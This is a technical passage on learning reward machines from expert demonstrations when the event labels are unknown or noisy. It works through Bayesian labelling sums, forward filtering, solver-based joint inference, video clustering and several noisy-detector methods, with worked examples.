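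This formula assumes that the labelling is the same in every episode. If the labels change between episodes, the learner has to sum over labellings within each episode and then multiply the sums. The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose a detector tells coffee from mail correctly 80% of the time, and an expert with $\beta = 10$ takes the detour on five trips. The detector reports coffee at X on four of them and mail on one.

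- If X holds the same item on every trip, the readings together favour coffee by $4^3 = 64$ to 1. The demonstrations and readings then favour "coffee, then office" over "mail, then office" by about 21 to 1.
- If somebody restocks X at random before each trip, and the expert knows with what, each reading is evidence about one trip only. A report of coffee multiplies the odds of the coffee task by 1.5 and a report of mail divides them by 1.5, so the odds are only about 3.4 to 1.

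The odds would stay at 1 to 1 in both cases without the detector. Further trips with the detector will eventually settle the question, but more slowly if the item keeps changing.

Labels can also change during an episode. A coffee machine may run dry, for example, and the expert may find out only on arrival. The learner then has to sum over every possible sequence of labels. With 20 steps and four labels there are about $10^{12}$ sequences, but a method called forward filtering avoids listing them. Let $q_t(\ell)$ be the probability of label $\ell$ at step $t$ given the detector's reading, and let $\alpha_t(u)$ be the total weight of all label sequences that put the machine in state $u$ at step $t$. All the weight starts on $u_0$, and at each step

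$$\alpha_t(u') = \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t, u') \sum_{u,\,\ell\,:\;\delta_u(u,\ell) = u'} \alpha_{t-1}(u)\, q_t(\ell).$$

The likelihood is the sum of $\alpha_t(u)$ over machine states after the last step. Computing it for a three-state machine takes $20 \times 3 \times 4 = 240$ small updates. The result is exact if the labels and the detector's errors are independent from step to step and the expert's action depends only on its cell and machine state.

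The expert's behaviour is evidence about the labels as well as about the machine. In the corridor with coffee at the west end, suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.9 that the expert has just collected coffee. An expert with coffee walks east with probability 0.95, and one without it does so with probability 0.05. If the expert walks east, the weights are $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ for "has coffee" and $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ for "no coffee yet". This step multiplies the likelihood by their sum, 0.86, and the probability that the expert has coffee rises to 0.994. If the expert stays where it is, that probability falls to 0.32.

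Forward filtering would give the wrong answer for a fixed labelling, because it would allow the same cell to hold coffee on the expert's first visit and mail on the second.

### Learning the labels and the machine together

Shehab and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed labelling that the learner knows nothing about and has no detector for. The learner does know the environment's dynamics and the expert's exact action probabilities after every history of cells up to some length. Each combination of a labelling and a machine structure therefore either fits those probabilities or does not, which simplifies the sum over labellings.

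The method extends the known-label algorithm, in which a solver assigns different machine states to any two histories after which the expert behaves differently in the same cell. The labels in the histories are now unknown, so the solver needs a second set of yes-or-no variables, which record whether cell $k$ has label $p$. The patrol task has 64 of these variables, the same number as for the machine's transitions.

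Let $B_p$ be a matrix with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ if label $p$ moves the machine from $i$ to $j$, and let $L_{pk}$ be 1 if cell $k$ has label $p$. With $m$ labels, the solver describes the effect of entering cell $k$ by

$$M_k = (B_1 \wedge L_{1k}) \vee \cdots \vee (B_m \wedge L_{mk}).$$

Each cell has exactly one label, so $M_k$ is the transition matrix of that label. Multiplying these matrices along a history gives the machine state at the end. The solver requires every conflicting pair of histories to end in different states. It also assigns label 1 to the first cell, which removes some solutions that differ only in label names.

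A depth of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ still guarantees success. The true machine and the solver's machine may now read different labels, but those labels depend only on the cell. The earlier proof therefore still applies, because the number of combinations of a cell and two machine states doesn't change.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on the patrol task and on a new task, pick-and-drop, in a grid of the same size. In pick-and-drop, a warehouse robot travels back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a four-cell danger zone. The table includes the earlier result for patrol with known labels.

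| Task | Depth of histories | Candidates that fit | Renamings of a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-drop | 3 | More than 150,000 | 12 |
| Pick-and-drop | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Patrol | 6 | 1,152 | 36 |
| Patrol | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| Patrol, labels known | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At depth 9, the learner recovered the true machine and the true grouping of cells in both tasks, apart from names. In patrol, there are six ways to name the machine states and $3! = 6$ ways to name the labels other than the first cell's, so the same answer has 36 versions. The 12 versions in pick-and-drop match what three machine states and four labels would give ($2! \times 3!$). The patrol result was the same with irregularly shaped rooms.

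After dividing out the renamings, at least $1{,}152/36 = 32$ different answers fit the patrol data at depth 6, compared with one when the labels are known. If all 32 were equally probable, not knowing the labels would add 5 bits of uncertainty. Both papers measure depth the same way, counting one label for each cell in the history, including the current one. The constraints also match, except that Shehab and colleagues do not say whether the 2026 experiments used the optional rule about repeated labels. The known-label learner recovered the true machine with or without that rule, but the figure of 1,152 might depend on it.

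Longer histories ruled out every wrong answer, so none of those answers was policy-equivalent to the true one. But longer histories take a lot of computation. The expert can produce 6,895 different histories of cells up to depth 6 and about 382,000 up to depth 9, which give 414 million conflicting pairs. The researchers gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final cell. Leaving out constraints can only let more candidates through, so sampling doesn't weaken the result. Their querying algorithm, which chooses pairs of longer histories that split the remaining candidates most evenly, needed only about 292,000 conflicting pairs.

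Real demonstrations would make the number of histories a bigger problem. By the standard used earlier, a learner needs about 4,500 visits to estimate the action probabilities after a single history. For 382,000 histories, it would need about 1.7 billion visits, even if the expert spread them evenly. A learner that knows the labels can combine histories of different cells that have the same labels. A Bayesian learner that doesn't know them could do the same for each labelling it considered, but it would have to consider a great many.

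The learner also needs a limit on the number of labels. Shehab and colleagues point out that one label per cell is always enough, but a high limit creates new ties. If the patrol learner could use a fifth label, it could divide a four-cell room between two labels in seven ways. If both labels have the same effect on the machine, the expert behaves the same under all seven. The prior over labellings would have to favour fewer labels.

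The renamings do no harm while the apprentice stays in the same grid, because all 36 versions treat each cell the same way. They matter in a new building, where the learner knows that "label 2" comes after "label 1" but not which cells have label 2. This is the same problem as the coffee-or-mail tie, but it affects every label at once.

### Finding events in video

A learner that can recognise events by sight has a way round this problem. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, learn reward machines from videos of a simulated robot arm moving blocks on a table. They assume that an expert's videos show important arrangements of the blocks more often than others. Their method has four steps:

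1. Convert each video frame into a list of numbers with ResNet-50, a neural network that other researchers trained to recognise objects in photographs.
2. Group similar frames with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and doesn't need to know how many there are.
3. Pick the frame nearest the centre of each cluster as its prototype. An event label is true whenever the current frame is close enough to the corresponding prototype.
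4. Create one machine state for each prototype, and connect the states in the orders seen in the demonstrations.

The machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the final arrangement, plus a potential-based bonus for progress towards it. Neither comes from the demonstrations.

The five tasks were to stack two or three blocks, place two or three blocks at set positions, and build a three-block pyramid. A scripted expert provided the demonstrations. One was enough for each stacking task, but placing three blocks took six because there are $3! = 6$ possible orders. The method found the correct machine for all five tasks. The researchers trained agents with these machines and compared them with agents that had a hand-written machine and exact block positions. The two groups learned at a similar pace on most tasks, but the hand-written machine led to higher rewards for stacking three blocks. Sometimes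 the robot placed a block correctly but the learned machine did not register it, which left the robot stuck at that stage until the episode ended.

These tasks make the inference easier than it would be in the office, because a picture of the table shows which blocks the robot has already placed. In the learned machine, each event always leads to the same state, whatever came before it. Such a machine can't represent "coffee and mail in either order, then office", because after the mail it would be in the same state whether or not the agent had coffee.

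Counting frames is also a weak test of what matters to the expert. In the delivery task, every trip starts at the junction, so the junction would appear in the videos as often as the office and could become an event. A likelihood based on planning compares the expert's route with the alternatives, so a cell doesn't count as important just because the expert couldn't avoid it.

Baert and colleagues tuned the clustering settings and the matching threshold separately for each task. The minimum cluster size, for example, ranged from 15 frames to 110. Different settings could produce different labels and a different machine, but the method returns only one set of labels and one machine. A Bayesian version would average over several plausible clusterings. People can still check the labels, because each comes with a prototype image that shows what it means.

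### Detectors that make mistakes

Other researchers assume that the learner knows which events matter but detects them unreliably. The methods below all learn from an agent's own exploration, with access to rewards or to whether an episode succeeded.

In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) consider a fixed labelling. Their learner keeps a probability for each label in each cell and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reading. To learn a machine, it treats a label as present if its probability is at least 0.5, then finds the smallest machine that matches the observed rewards. When the probabilities have changed enough, it discards the machine and starts again with the new labels.

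A single wrong label can make a task impossible for a reward machine to express. In the paper's example, the office has two rows of five cells. The agent starts at the left end of the top row, with coffee in the next cell. The office is the fourth cell of the bottom row, and the two cells to its left contain obstacles. Suppose the detector also reports an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row, where there is none. An agent that walks along the top row and steps down into the office reads "coffee, nothing, obstacle, office" and receives a reward of 1. An agent that steps down one cell earlier, onto a real obstacle, reads the same labels and receives 0. No reward machine can give different rewards for the same labels. (The second route in the paper is different. It has an obstacle where the first has an empty cell, so a machine could distinguish the two.) *Robust Reward Machine Learning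 and Execution in Noisy Environments* states the general requirement that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward.

Verginis and colleagues tested their method on house floor plans, where the task was to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. The learner inferred a reward machine in all 75 plans. When it didn't update its label probabilities, it inferred one in only 63, and the median training time rose from under 50,000 steps to about 190,000. In an office world, a detector that was always wrong worked as well as one that was always right, because the learner knew how each one behaved. A detector is useless only if it reports an event equally often whether or not the event occurs.

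Rounding works here because the learner visits the same cells many times and the errors average out. Rounding is riskier if the layout changes between episodes, as it does in the experiments in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, PROB-IRM, uses Bayes' rule to convert each detector reading into a probability that the event happened. That probability can be low even for a good detector. If one cell in 108 holds coffee and the agent visits all cells equally often, a detector that is right 95% of the time is wrong 85% of the time when it reports coffee.

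PROB-IRM then draws several label sequences for each episode according to these probabilities. A logic-based learner looks for a short machine that gives the right outcome for as many of the sampled sequences as possible, so a doubtful reading has less influence than a clear one. While the agent acts, it tracks its machine state by forward filtering, without the term for the expert's action.

In office grids with random layouts, agents trained this way often did as well as agents with hand-written machines. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of a task with four locations to visit in order. When all the detectors for the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably as long as a reported event was real at least 75% of the time. At 50%, it didn't finish within 24 hours. When Parać and colleagues rounded readings that were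 right 80% of the time, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but with a cut-off of 0.9 the agents misread every event and learned nothing.

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2023) assumes perfect labels and treats only the machine state as hidden. The agent explores at random and records cells, labels and rewards. The learner's initial model has one copy of the environment for each machine state, with a small probability of moving between copies. The learner then runs the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden states (by forward filtering and a backward pass) and re-estimating the transition probabilities. Finally, it merges states to obtain a deterministic automaton.

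This worked for automata with up to five states in grids up to five by five. An older solver-based method timed out after 150,000 seconds on the five-state task in a three-by-three grid. Abate and colleagues prove that the automaton may not be unique even with perfect labels. If every path to the office passes the coffee, rewards can't show whether the coffee is necessary. Their learner tries removing each label from the automaton and leaves it out if the automaton still predicts every recorded outcome correctly. This is in effect a prior in favour of fewer labels.

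### The same problems without rewards

None of these learners would work unchanged from demonstrations alone. PROB-IRM needs to know which episodes failed. If the learner assumes that every demonstration succeeded, a short machine that accepts everything fits them without error. Replacing rewards with actions in the Baum-Welch algorithm would give a policy for each hidden state, but not the reward.

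The learner would have to use a model of the expert, as in the formulas at the start of this section. That means solving a planning problem for each machine, and for each labelling too if the expert knows the layout in advance, but it lets the expert's actions correct the detector. Suppose the learner in the two-row office knows that the task is to take coffee to the office without touching an obstacle, and the detector gives a probability of 0.6 to the false obstacle. If that obstacle were real, every route to the office would be blocked, and the modelled expert would choose at random among four possible moves at each step. The direct route takes four moves, so its probability would be $1/256$. If the obstacle isn't there, a reliable expert takes this route almost every time. One direct trip lowers the probability of the obstacle from 0.6 to about 0.006. If the learner had rounded 0.6 up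 to 1 beforehand, the trip could not have lowered it.

This correction relies on the expert knowing the true labels. If someone replaces the coffee at X with mail and doesn't tell the expert, the expert will keep making the detour for coffee. A learner with a perfect detector will then conclude that the task is "mail, then office".
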